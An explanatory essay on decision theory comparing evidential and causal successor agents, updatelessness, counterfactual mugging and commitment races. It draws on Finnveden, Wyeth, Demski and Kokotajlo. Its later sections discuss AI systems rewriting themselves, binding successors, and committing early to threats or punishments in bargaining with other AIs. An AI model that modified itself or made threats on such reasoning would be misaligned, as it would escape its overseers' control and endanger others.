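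Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023), argues that the parent will want its successor to base its decisions on the parent's correlations. His argument concerns agents that can't observe or predict each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice might cooperate because she thinks Bob reasons as she does, or because she thinks Bob will foresee her choice and respond to it. To study similarity alone, Finnveden makes a "no prediction" assumption, under which Alice's choice gives her no evidence about anything Bob can observe except his own choice and its effects. This excludes scans, leaks and eyewitness reports as well as forecasts. He also assumes that choices correlate only because each agent thinks the other may be following a similar procedure.

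He measures the correlation by the difference that Alice's choice makes to her expectations about Bob. If x and y are Alice's options and x′ is Bob's counterpart of x, then

d(B|A) = P(Bob does x′ | Alice does x) − P(Bob does x′ | Alice does y).

d(B|A) is calculated from Alice's own probabilities. If she thinks Bob is 75% likely to cooperate if she does and 25% likely if she doesn't, d(B|A) is 0.5. It is 1 for an exact copy of her and 0 for someone whose choice is unrelated to hers. In the two-button example, d(B|A) is the difference p − p′ as an EDT agent would calculate it. Finnveden calls it Alice's "acausal influence" on Bob, although nothing she does affects him.

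### The parent's correlations and the successor's

In Finnveden's main example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. They can choose a program that always defects or an updateless EDT agent, which uses its parent's original beliefs to work out what its own act would be evidence for. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either program, and she sees no correlation between his choice of program and hers. But she is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike.

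Alice chooses which program to deploy, and that program then chooses whether to cooperate. If she deploys the updateless agent, it will cooperate, because it assigns a 50% chance to facing its counterpart, which will match its choice. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 to it, and defecting is worth nothing. Bob's updateless agent would cooperate for the same reason.

| Alice deploys | Bob deploys the defector (50%) | Bob deploys the updateless agent (50%) | Expected value |
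|---|---|---|---|
| The defector | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| The updateless agent | −$1 | $9 | $4 |

Alice deploys the defector because her choice of program gives her no evidence about what Bob has deployed or what his program will do. She expects to receive $5 on average whichever program she deploys, so she sees no point in paying $1. The updateless agent values defection less than Alice does, because it treats its own defection as evidence that its counterpart defects too.

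The example needs Bob to differ from Alice. If he were an EDT agent in the same position and reasoned as she does, Alice should expect their choices of program to correlate. Her beliefs make more sense if Bob picks his program by tossing a coin. The programs would then be closely correlated even though Alice and Bob were not, just as two strangers might happen to buy the same chess computer.

Now suppose that the parents' choices do correlate, so that Bob is more likely to deploy a cooperating program if Alice does. The payoffs are the same as with the two buttons, so she should deploy the cooperator if

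d(B|A) > 0.1.

If Bob has a 60% chance of deploying a cooperator when she does and a 40% chance when she doesn't, her cooperator is worth $5 and her defector $4. In general, the parent wants a cooperative successor when b × d(B|A) > c, which is the CDT parent's inequality with d(B|A) in place of δ.

This condition does not depend on the correlation between the two programs. If Alice's own d(B|A) were only 0.05, she would expect to lose $0.50 by deploying a cooperator, even if the two programs were perfectly correlated. If her d(B|A) were 0.5, she would expect to gain $4 by deploying a program with a fixed instruction to cooperate, even if it had nothing in common with Bob's program.

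This gives an EDT agent a reason to change itself. Suppose Alice's decisions correlate with Bob's today but not with Carol's, and she expects that after a year of study she will think like Carol and not like Bob. If she stays an ordinary EDT agent, next year she will give up resources to help Carol and stop helping Bob. As she judges it today, helping Carol gains her nothing, while adopting a policy of helping Bob is evidence that Bob is adopting a policy of helping her, so she would rather bind herself to keep helping Bob.

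Finnveden points out that an ordinary EDT agent changes in three ways at once when it learns something. It knows a new fact, e; it knows what it chose earlier; and it asks what its present choice is evidence for, rather than its earlier one. A parent agent (A1 in the table) can design its successor (A2) to have some of these changes without the others.

| | Without the new fact | With the new fact |
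|---|---|---|
| What the parent's choice is evidence for | d(B given A1) | d(B given A1 and e) |
| What the successor's choice is evidence for | d(B given A2) | d(B given A2 and e) |

An ordinary EDT agent starts at the top left and ends up at the bottom right. The updateless agent that Alice declined to deploy stays at the bottom left. Finnveden argues that an EDT parent wants its successor to use the top right, and so keep learning about the world while caring only about the parent's correlations. Son-of-EDT is therefore not updateless EDT, at least in its most natural form. Finnveden only suspects that this holds beyond his example, but the inequality suggests why it should. A parent that can't affect or learn anything about the other party through its successor's correlations has no reason to give anything up for them.

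### Evidence about the parent's correlations

The successor may need to investigate, because the parent often doesn't know how strongly it correlates with somebody. Finnveden considers a game in which Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so cooperating is worthwhile if d(B|A) is above one third. Each can first press a button that reveals whether they are strongly correlated, with a d of 0.5, or weakly correlated, with a d of 0.1. If p is the probability that the correlation is strong, always paying is worth

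0.5p − 0.7(1 − p),

and pressing the button and then paying only if the correlation is strong is worth 0.5p minus the price of the button. At p = 0.5, always paying loses $0.10 on average, so Alice would give up to $0.25 for the information. At p = 0.8, always paying gains $0.26, and the information is worth up to $0.14 because it would sometimes save her from a bad deal. She will buy any evidence that is cheap enough and could change her decision.

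A button like this might reveal which procedure Bob follows, if Alice already knows which procedures resemble her own. Finnveden also considers a case where Alice has all the facts about Bob's procedure, and the button reveals how strong a correlation she would see after more philosophical reflection. He admits that this case is harder to model, since ordinary probability theory describes uncertainty about facts better than uncertainty about logic or philosophy.

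It is also hard to check an estimate of d. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob has a 90% chance of cooperating if she does and a 30% chance if she doesn't. She will either cooperate or not, so only one of these probabilities can be tested. People who work on acausal deals have disagreed about such numbers. One suggestion is to test the rules of thumb behind them on other problems whose answers anyone can check, and then put more trust in the estimates of d from whichever party's rules do better. This assumes that rules that work on checkable problems also work for the probability that can't be tested.

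The successor must not treat the parent's choice as evidence in this calculation. Suppose Alice's successor wants to know how much influence Bob had on her choice, and it takes as given that she cooperated. The probability that she cooperated is then 1 whether or not Bob cooperated, so Bob's influence comes out as zero. The same would happen with any choice and any partner, so a successor that reasoned this way would drop every deal.

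Other evidence doesn't have this effect. Let x and y be Bob's options, x′ Alice's counterpart of x, and e a fact that Alice's successor might learn. If the successor updates on e, the average value of Bob's influence is the sum, over the possible values of e, of

P(e) × [P(x′ | x, e) − P(x′ | y, e)].

Bob's influence before anyone learns e is the sum of

P(e | x) × P(x′ | x, e) − P(e | y) × P(x′ | y, e).

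The two sums are equal if P(e | x) and P(e | y) both equal P(e), which follows from the "no prediction" assumption. So an investigation may raise or lower the successor's estimate of Bob's influence, but the parent can't expect it to do either on average. Finnveden guesses that the successor can safely use any information that isn't a causal result of the parent's choice, but he doesn't know exactly what algorithm the successor should follow.

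A parent that can't bind its successor is choosier about which evidence it will pay for. Suppose Alice can pay to press a button that reveals only whether Bob correlates with her as she is today. Tomorrow's Alice will be an ordinary EDT agent with correlations of her own, so she won't act on the result, and today's Alice has no reason to pay. If the button instead reveals only whether Bob correlates with tomorrow's Alice, today's Alice doesn't want her later self to act on the result. She pays only if the evidence bears on both correlations.

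If Alice and Bob disagree about what the evidence will show, they may turn the deal into a bet. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that their correlation is strong, and he thinks there is a 50% chance. Ignoring the price of the button, cooperating only if the correlation is strong is worth $0.05 to her and $0.25 to him. If Bob instead pays when the correlation is weak, which Alice thinks is much more likely, the deal is worth $0.17 to her and still $0.25 to him. Finnveden doesn't think this is unique to acausal deals, since people with different beliefs can bet on anything.

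### Whom to help when influence runs one way

Alice's influence on Bob need not equal Bob's influence on Alice. They may have different evidence about each other, or disagree about how similar they are. Finnveden gives an example with three people in a circle. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice, with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others.

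It might seem that Alice should help Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But if she sends money to the person she influences, this is evidence that Bob does likewise, and the person Bob influences is Carol. Alice would pay $1 and get nothing. If she sends money to Carol, who influences her, this is evidence that Bob sends money to the person who influences him, and that person is Alice. She expects to gain

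0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

Each of them therefore helps the person who can influence their choice. The arrangement works only because the influence returns to Alice. If Carol influenced nobody, she would have no reason to help Bob, Bob would have no reason to help Alice, and Alice would have no reason to help anyone. Finnveden says such a deal needs either a closed circle, which can have as few as two people, or an infinite line.

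He then adds three buttons at $0.10 each, which reveal whether each person's influence on the next is really 1 or 0. The two values are equally likely, and each person's is independent of the others'. Alice could use a button to find out whether she can influence Bob, or whether Carol can influence her.

| Alice's policy | Expected payment to Carol | Expected receipt from Bob | Price of button | Net gain |
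|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Pay only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| Pay only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |

Checking whether she can influence Bob halves what Alice pays, but it also halves what she receives. When she does influence Bob, he adopts the same policy and checks whether he can influence Carol. Half the time he can't, so he keeps his money. If Alice instead checks whether Carol can influence her, Bob's matching policy is to check whether Alice can influence him. Whenever her choice affects Bob, he finds that she can, and he pays. Alice saves $0.50 and loses only the price of the button.

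So the successor should investigate who could influence its parent, but not whom its parent could influence, except where the two are connected. Finnveden calls this "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. It seems to imply that an agent should go with its first impression of how much influence it has and never think about the question again. He finds some reassurance in the symmetrical game, where learning about one's own influence is the same as learning about the other party's.

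A market analogy helps explain the result. Carol's influence on Alice gives Carol a reason to care what Alice does, much as a buyer cares about a seller's goods. Learning which buyers value her goods most helps Alice send the goods to them, but learning how much she values Bob's goods would mostly change Bob's bargaining power. If everyone starts with the same beliefs, the second kind of learning only moves gains from one party to another, so people who dislike risk would rather avoid it.

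### Seeing what the other party did

An EDT agent can still have an incentive to cooperate after learning how somebody reasons, but it tends to lose that incentive once it learns what they did. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, illustrates this with a game for twenty people who think in similar ways. Each can take $5 or give $2 to each of the other nineteen. If everyone gives, each receives $38, and if everyone takes, each receives $5. An EDT agent gives if each of the others is more likely to give when it gives than when it takes, by a difference in probability of more than 5/38, or about 0.13.

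In Oesterheld's version with a "devious postal worker", a participant arrives at the post office with a card committing them to give. The postal worker, who has become very good at predicting these games, says that eighteen of the other nineteen participants will take the money. The participant would now get $2 by giving and $7 by taking. Their own choice is no longer evidence about what the others will do, so an EDT agent changes its card. It would also switch to taking if it heard that all the others were giving, since it would then get $43 instead of $38. The postal worker tells every participant what the others will do, so nearly all of them take the money.

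How much of the incentive remains depends on how reliable the information is. Suppose each player can pay $1 to send the other $10, and Bob is 75% likely to cooperate if Alice does and 25% likely if she doesn't. Alice's influence is then 0.5. If she first gets a report of what Bob did that is right 90% of the time, her influence falls to about 0.21, and she still cooperates. At 99% reliability it falls to about 0.03, and she defects whichever act the report describes. The incentive disappears at a reliability of about 96%.

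It also matters whose act the agent has seen. In another of Finnveden's circles, each person can pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right, after learning whether that neighbour paid. (To start, one person hears a random answer.) Alice has learned whether Carol, on her right, paid, so she has little influence on Carol. But Alice's own money would come from Bob, on her left, and she hasn't seen his choice. She still pays, because her paying is evidence that Bob pays.

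An EDT agent has a reason to commit in advance if it expects to learn something that would change its choice. Before reaching the post office, each participant in Oesterheld's game can commit to giving no matter what the clerk says, and that commitment is evidence that the others are committing too. A similar commitment would help the EDT agent that paid a predictor $100,000 not to reveal the contents of the opaque box. Using the same 95% figures, that agent expects to keep $850,000 after the payment. If it could commit to taking one box whatever it saw, it would expect $950,000 and could ignore the threat.

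An EDT agent that never had the chance to bind itself will act on what it knows, even if it would earlier have committed to do something else. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* illustrates this with a pair of bets. On Sunday, Beauty can bet on a coin toss, winning slightly more than $15 on heads and losing slightly less than $15 on tails. She will wake once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, she can take a second bet, which loses slightly less than $20 on heads and wins slightly more than $5 on tails. If she takes every bet, she loses about $5 however the coin lands.

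On Sunday, Beauty would commit to taking only the first bet. Without that commitment, she may also take the later ones. On some views of how to reason about one's own place in the world, waking up makes tails twice as likely as heads. Beauty also expects to choose the same way each time she wakes, so tails would bring her two wins. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that taking the later bets is not a mistake, because an agent can choose only among the options it still has. On this view, an EDT agent benefits from binding itself in advance because its later choices will be reasonable but still bad for its earlier self.

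### How the limit differs from a causal parent's

An EDT parent chooses the design s with the highest value of

E(U | S = s),

which is the CDT parent's formula without the "do". Removing it changes which deals the successor will keep. The table assumes that the parent doesn't know what the other party did, except in the last row, and that any correlation or forecast is good enough to make the deal worthwhile. It goes beyond Finnveden's argument, because several of the parties in it make predictions.

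| Why the other party acts as it does | Successor of a CDT parent | Successor of an EDT parent |
|---|---|---|
| It scanned the successor | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal |
| It scanned the parent before the modification | Doesn't keep it | Keeps the deal |
| It acts after the modification, using an old snapshot of the parent | Doesn't keep it | Keeps the deal |
| It reasons like the parent, out of causal contact | Doesn't keep it | Keeps the deal |
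| It reasons like the successor but not the parent, out of causal contact | Doesn't keep it | Doesn't keep it |
| The parent already knows what it did | Doesn't keep it | Doesn't keep it |

The informal claim that an agent would change itself only for deals that start afterwards is therefore wrong for an EDT parent. At 7am, an EDT agent regards building a one-boxer as evidence that a predictor who scanned the agent at 6am has filled the box. In Retro Blackmail, an EDT agent would take the patch that a CDT agent pays to avoid, because it decides before it knows whether the virus is coming, and taking the patch is evidence that the researcher has foreseen this choice and will leave the agent alone.

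Oesterheld likewise argues that a CDT agent's commitment to cooperate with its future copies wouldn't extend to agents in distant parts of the universe, though he allows for a weaker kind of cooperation if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is right. By contrast, he thinks an agent that rejects CDT should be willing to commit itself for as long as it lacks the information that would spoil the deal, even if the predictor based its prediction on a past version of the agent.

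An EDT parent has a limit too, but it depends on the parent's information. A deal can include an event from a million years ago if the parent's choice is evidence about it, but not an event next week whose outcome the parent already knows. The limit may also exclude new correlations. When nobody can observe or predict the successor, it ignores agents that resemble it but not its parent, whereas a CDT parent's successor cooperates with any copy that somebody makes of it.

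Even an accurate forecast of the successor may not be enough. One participant in an online discussion described a predictor that knows what CDT and LDT each recommend in Newcomb's problem but can't tell which one an undecided agent will adopt. Since the agent's choice of theory then gives no evidence about what is in the box, an EDT parent would choose a two-boxing successor, just as Alice chose the defector.

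The EDT parent's wider range matters in practice only if its correlations are strong enough. Oesterheld argues that a large universe makes up for weak ones. In his donation game, the threshold correlation falls from 0.13 with nineteen other players to 0.0025 with a thousand, and a large enough universe may contain an enormous number of agents who think about such problems similarly. He doesn't expect real-life correlations to be as strong as those in the thought experiments, and says that even if he received a letter inviting him to such a game, he wouldn't see his choice as nearly determining everyone else's.

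DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this idea should guide what people or early AI systems do. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. That would be a serious problem for these deals, because agents with the same values would mostly help each other's goals anyway, so the gains come mainly from deals between parties who want different things. If d is high only among agents who share values, an EDT parent may correlate with many agents but still have few deals worth building into its successor.

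### Whether son-of-EDT is the best theory available

Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, suggests that son-of-EDT may be as good a theory of agency as anyone can find. He reaches this view by criticizing updateless decision theory. An updateless agent whose earlier beliefs were badly wrong may follow a bad policy forever, even after seeing the evidence against it. Wyeth thinks the danger is greater when the agent also defers to its earlier beliefs about mathematics, and he says he wouldn't build a robot that way.

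An EDT agent choosing its own policy uses everything it knows at the time. Wyeth expects it to succeed in Newcomblike problems it foresaw, which he thinks is as much as anyone can reasonably ask. Apart from problems that date from around the agent's creation, he sees no practical case where it should do much worse than an updateless agent.

He also argues that people who debate decision theory already reason this way. They use what they know about the world to work out which policy would make the best agent. If their reasoning is sound by the usual standards of probability, he doubts they could find anything better than what an EDT agent would choose to become.

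This argument depends on judging policies evidentially. A causal theorist could say that people who debate decision theory are asking which design would have the best effects, and conclude that no design can do better than son-of-CDT. Each parent ranks its own kind of successor highest, so these rankings can't show which parent to trust. Wyeth's case against deferring to ignorant earlier beliefs avoids this weakness because a causal theorist could also accept it.

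One of Wyeth's own reservations is that an EDT agent free to modify itself might start as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing, and would then have many of the problems he sees in updateless agents. He replies that letting a newly created agent modify itself is unsafe whatever decision theory it follows, unless somebody can undo the damage. An agent might also need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to change, and by then it would know more.

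Wyeth is more worried that son-of-EDT isn't a clean theory. EDT doesn't "tile", meaning an EDT agent wouldn't necessarily build successors that follow EDT. It might make one obscure modification after another until nobody could understand its policy. He calls the scheme "highly heuristic and ramshackle", though he suspects people could still analyse how such an agent behaves in the problems they care about. There may be no useful unified theory of rationality to replace it.

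Finnveden's work suggests that the successor would update its beliefs about the world, so a parent could lock in whose interests the successor will serve without also locking in the parent's factual mistakes. It would also have a stable standard for judging further changes, since it would choose its own successors by what the original parent's choice was evidence for. That might prevent the long series of modifications that Wyeth fears. But Finnveden's design is incomplete, and he worked it out for agents that can't see or predict each other. He notes that if Alice and Bob could see each other's deployed programs, Alice would do much better to deploy the updateless agent than the defector.

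Some readers of Wyeth's post found his account a sensible way to understand updatelessness. One objected that updateless theories aim to make commitments unnecessary, and that it is misleading to treat the ignorant agent that chooses the policy and the informed agent that carries it out as one agent. This reader preferred to see them as separate agents that coordinate, with the informed one deciding when to defer. The informed agent could then reject a policy that rested on a plain mistake, but it could also reject a deal once it learned that the deal would leave it worse off. Wyeth's parent avoids that problem by binding its successor, so it has to decide in advance which later discoveries would justify breaking a deal.

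## Committing from an earlier point of view, and how early

An updateless agent does what it would have committed itself to do before it learned what it now knows, so it doesn't have to bind its successor. Soares and Fallenstein call this method policy selection. A policy lists what the agent would do after each thing it might observe. The agent ranks whole policies by the beliefs it started with, called its prior, and then follows the best one. If the best policy is to refuse blackmail, the agent refuses even after it receives a demand. Soares and Fallenstein say that it acts as if it can't tell whether it is seeing a real demand or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast.

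An agent that selects policies can always select the one an updating agent follows, which is to do whatever looks best after each observation. It will select that policy if no other is better. It therefore never does worse than the updating agent, as judged by the prior.

In the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses one response at a time. If it observes o, it picks the act a with the highest value of

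E(U | Π(o) = a),

where Π is its policy and the average uses the prior. In 2010 Dai had the agent choose the whole policy π at once, by the highest value of

E(U | Π = π).

Demski explains why with an example in which an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, forgetting its first choice before it makes the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. The agent knows which round it is in. If it thinks that, whatever it does in this round, it presses red in the other with probability r, then it expects to earn 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) from green. The first version therefore presses red if r is above two thirds. The second version compares whole policies and presses green twice.

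### Counterfactual mugging

The usual test case for updatelessness is counterfactual mugging, which Demski credits to Nesov (2009). Omega, the predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on tails, and gives it $10,000 if so. The agent knows the rules and trusts Omega.

Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

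0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen tails, paying only costs it $100. Omega doesn't have to be perfect. If it predicts correctly with probability a, being a payer adds

$5,000 × (2a − 1) − $50,

which is positive when a is above 50.5%.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse once they have seen tails, although either might have paid thousands of dollars beforehand to bind itself. An agent has to bind itself before it learns the result, which may happen some time after the coin lands. A CDT agent also has to do so before Omega copies its code for the forecast.

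| Agent | Omega will read the agent's present code | Omega is using an old copy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, before it learns the result | Binds itself to pay | Doesn't bind itself |
| EDT, before it learns the result | Binds itself to pay | Binds itself to pay |
| CDT or EDT, after seeing tails | Refuses | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT, after seeing tails | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless agent with logical counterfactuals, after seeing tails | Pays | Pays |

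Updateless CDT refuses to pay when Omega relies on an old copy of the agent, because policy selection changes which beliefs the agent uses but not its counterfactuals. It pays in Retro Blackmail for the same reason. It picks the policy with the highest E(U | do(Π = π)), and by that measure a policy of paying Omega costs $50 on average and gains nothing.

People who would refuse to pay on tails have called the case for paying circular. Payers do better on average, but that average includes the heads outcome, and the dispute is over whether an agent that has seen tails should still count it. Defenders answer that someone considering the puzzle now hasn't seen any coin land, and from that position it is plainly better to be a payer. This is a good reason to bind oneself today, but a weaker reason to pay for an agent that has already seen tails and didn't bind itself beforehand.

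The updateless agent must also keep caring about money in a situation it knows didn't arise. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, points out that UDT assumes an agent without "indexical" values, which are values that refer to the agent's own position, such as wanting this particular copy of oneself to be rich. Humans seem to have such values. Dai is no longer sure UDT is even on the right track.

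### Which discoveries the policy should use

An updateless agent may still use much of what it learns. The forum post *Doubts about Updatelessness* has an example with smaller stakes, which works the same way with a biased coin. Suppose the coin has a 75% chance of landing on one side, that side is equally likely to be heads or tails, and a label records which it is. Omega gives the agent $2 on heads if the agent would have paid $1 on tails. The agent is allowed to read the label first.

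If it ignores the label and always pays, it averages $0.50. If it pays only when the label favours heads, it averages

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625,

so it should read the label. This assumes that when the coin lands heads and Omega imagines tails, it imagines the agent reading the same label. If Omega imagined a label favouring tails instead, the imagined agent would refuse, and the real one would get nothing on heads. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that an agent should learn everything that the other party's hypothetical leaves unchanged, and only then choose its policy.

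Demski reaches a similar result for a coin of unknown bias, which Omega tosses several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those demonstration tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. If Omega averages over every set of demonstration tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw. So how the other party forecasts the agent's behavior determines which discoveries justify backing out of a deal.

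### When the unknown fact is a calculation

Omega could also use a distant digit of pi instead of the coin. Ignoring observations is then not enough, because the agent might calculate the digit while comparing policies. To be updateless about calculations, the agent would have to choose its policy using a small, fixed amount of computation and treat the result of any longer computation as an observation.

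An informal argument in an online discussion starts from this requirement and concludes that "updateless X" and "son of X" are the same agent. A policy for long calculations assigns an act to each result they might have. A program that does the calculations and then performs the assigned act does the same thing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a program. Being updateless about calculations therefore means that an agent with little computing power uses its decision theory, X, to choose the program it will run when it has more. Any agent that can rewrite itself as its computing power grows already faces this choice, and the program it chooses is its successor, the "son of X".

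If this is right, an updateless agent has all the limits of the theory that chose its policy. Updateless CDT is then son-of-CDT, which is consistent with both paying in Retro Blackmail. The equivalence is harder to reconcile with Finnveden's example, where Alice, an EDT agent, declines to deploy an updateless EDT agent. But "updateless" covers two designs. The program Alice rejects keeps her early beliefs and chooses each act based on what that act would be evidence for. In the informal argument, the early agent chooses the whole policy based on what that choice is evidence for, and the later agent only carries it out. The two designs lead to the same acts if the early choice and the later act correlate with the same things, but in Alice's case the choice and the act correlate with different things.

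The person who proposed the equivalence found "son of" agents unsatisfying. Understanding one requires working out what X would turn into and then what that agent would do, and anyone with good reasons to favour the resulting theory would probably have given it its own name. One reply was that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. That is persuasive if trust is all or nothing, but somebody could trust a CDT agent's decisions almost always, except when others predict its behaviour from its old code, and the successor it builds will have the same weakness.

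Another participant thought policy selection was the wrong way to get versions of an agent to cooperate. It resembles getting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by making the players identical, and versions with different amounts of computing power may not reason identically. This participant preferred to give all the versions one fixed definition of what they value and let them coordinate as strangers would. The definition would have to cover situations a given version has ruled out. A son-of-CDT agent's values don't do this properly, since they ignore alternatives that weren't in the future when it was built. The participant admitted being confused about how to write such a definition, and someone else asked how anyone knew strangers could cooperate so widely.

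*Doubts about Updatelessness* raises a more basic problem with muggings that use mathematical facts. Suppose an agent is good enough at mathematics to know the digit in advance. If Omega pays out on that digit, the agent can safely adopt a policy of paying on the other one, since it will never have to, and it receives Omega's money. If Omega collects on that digit, the agent adopts a policy of refusing and loses nothing.

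Omega could try to prevent this by imagining that the agent's calculation gives the wrong digit. But an agent might calculate the digit in many ways, some too well disguised for Omega to recognise, and altering them all consistently would mean altering the rest of mathematics too. Suppose Omega alters only the obvious methods, and the true digit is the one on which it pays out. An agent using a disguised method still gets the true digit in Omega's hypothetical and agrees to pay, so Omega rewards it. An agent using an ordinary method gets the false digit, refuses and receives nothing. The two would differ only in how they do arithmetic, which makes the game unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard. The post concludes that these problems are about influencing what the predictor computes, and that agents can handle them without caring about impossible worlds.

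### Racing to commit

Somebody also has to decide how long an agent should think before it fixes its policy. If it stops too soon, its beliefs about mathematics may be so poor that it picks a terrible policy. If it thinks for too long, it will have worked out facts that rule out deals, including what other agents have committed to do.

A participant in the discussion about "son of" agents warned that this could lead to an arms race. If several developers are each building an AI system, each would like its own system to commit early, so that the other systems have to take its commitments as given and it doesn't learn of theirs first. Each developer therefore has a reason to give its system less time to think before committing than would otherwise be best. The proposer of the equivalence had no solution, but planned to treat thinking time as an adjustable parameter and try to prove that an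 agent with enough thinking time does well on sufficiently distant problems.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalises the worry to any agent that chooses purely by expected consequences and doesn't care how its options came about. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats such an opponent. Kokotajlo credits Garrabrant, Dai and Demski with earlier descriptions of the acausal case, in which bluffing is impossible and each agent can reason about the other's thinking.

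Some made-up payoffs for Chicken show how the race can go wrong. Winning is worth 3, swerving while the other goes straight is worth 1, and a crash costs 10. An agent that waits to see what the other has committed to will probably have to swerve, for a score of 1. An agent that commits to going straight, and thinks the other will swerve with probability p, expects

3p − 10(1 − p).

The expected payoff from committing is more than 1 if p, the probability that the other agent swerves, is above 11/13, or about 85%. If two agents each start out 90% confident that the other will swerve, each expects 1.7 from committing, so both commit and lose 10. Either could have avoided the crash by learning more about the other, but each expected that learning more would make it lose the game.

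Kokotajlo says that being first in such a race depends on which commitments an agent knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, so two agents that never meet could race. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so he thinks agents of this kind have a strong incentive to do it as soon as they can.

Well-meant commitments can also conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A's gain is proportional to the square root of the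 money it receives, while B's is proportional to the money itself. The Nash solution gives A $33.33 and B $66.67, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $38.20 and B $61.80. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to $104.87. Each would then regard the other's demand as bullying, and they may fight over the extra $4.87.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. He answers that agents are under pressure to commit before thinking the matter through, so an agent may commit while it is less wise than it will become. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself. He doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

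One suggested precaution is for an agent to keep learning mathematics and physics while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. It could use the time to look for bargaining methods that fail less badly. Some people also expect the incentive to bully to weaken if many agents are firmly disposed not to give in, since threatening them wastes resources. A critic replied that threateners may also have committed in advance, and may carry out their threats even when they gain nothing.

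*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that each party avoid simulating the other until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found what may be a fatal flaw. The post now claims only that if both parties race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal can keep the overlap from becoming a disaster. That might help with the disputed $4.87, but it wouldn't stop the parties from racing.

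### Whether an updateless agent can keep learning

Some people expect very capable agents to avoid these troubles by being updateless. A critic argued in 2024 that updatelessness solves few bargaining problems, because acting on information helps an agent choose well but can also give other parties power over what it does. In Chicken, an agent that swerves whenever its opponent has committed to going straight gives the opponent a reason to commit.

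The critic considered letting the agent learn everything and then decide which facts to use. Other parties can exploit that decision if it depends on the facts, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless about them. No simple rule separates the facts that are safe to use from the rest, so each agent has to rely on its own guesses about how others behave. The critic thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

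A defender of updatelessness objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information unless somebody specifically punishes it for knowing something, because it reacts to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. The critic accepted this and said that talk of agents being scared to learn had been a caricature. But the bargaining problem remains, because agents with different priors will still want their acts to depend on different facts, and their policies may clash. The two drivers who crash in Chicken could both be updateless and know everything by the time they collide.

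Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, raises a different problem, which occurs even without a rival. He alters counterfactual mugging so that Omega returns every week with the same offer about the same coin toss. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 every week, forever. If it landed heads, Omega gives $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid after tails. Judged by the agent's prior, the deal is as good in week 100 as in week 1, so an agent following UDT keeps paying. After tails, it has paid a total of $10,000 by week 100 and received nothing. Demski expects many readers to feel increasingly foolish about paying, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

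The underlying problem is that an updateless agent may keep basing its choices on worlds it has learned it isn't in. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses counterfactual muggings to please the lizards, even after finding out that it lives on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds like this.

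One reader replied that worlds that penalise a policy might balance those that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how common the problem was, but he doubted that everything would cancel. Another reader pointed out that ordinary agents can also give too much weight to imaginary gods. Demski thinks UDT has the problem in a worse form, because it keeps giving weight to worlds the agent has already ruled out.

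An updateless agent can seemingly handle ordinary uncertainty with a policy that depends on what it learns. Suppose it doesn't know whether rainbows or puppies are worth making, but it will find out. The two cases are equally likely. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, making puppies is worth 90 if puppies are, and making the wrong thing is worth nothing. Making whichever turns out to matter averages 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so the agent uses what it learns.

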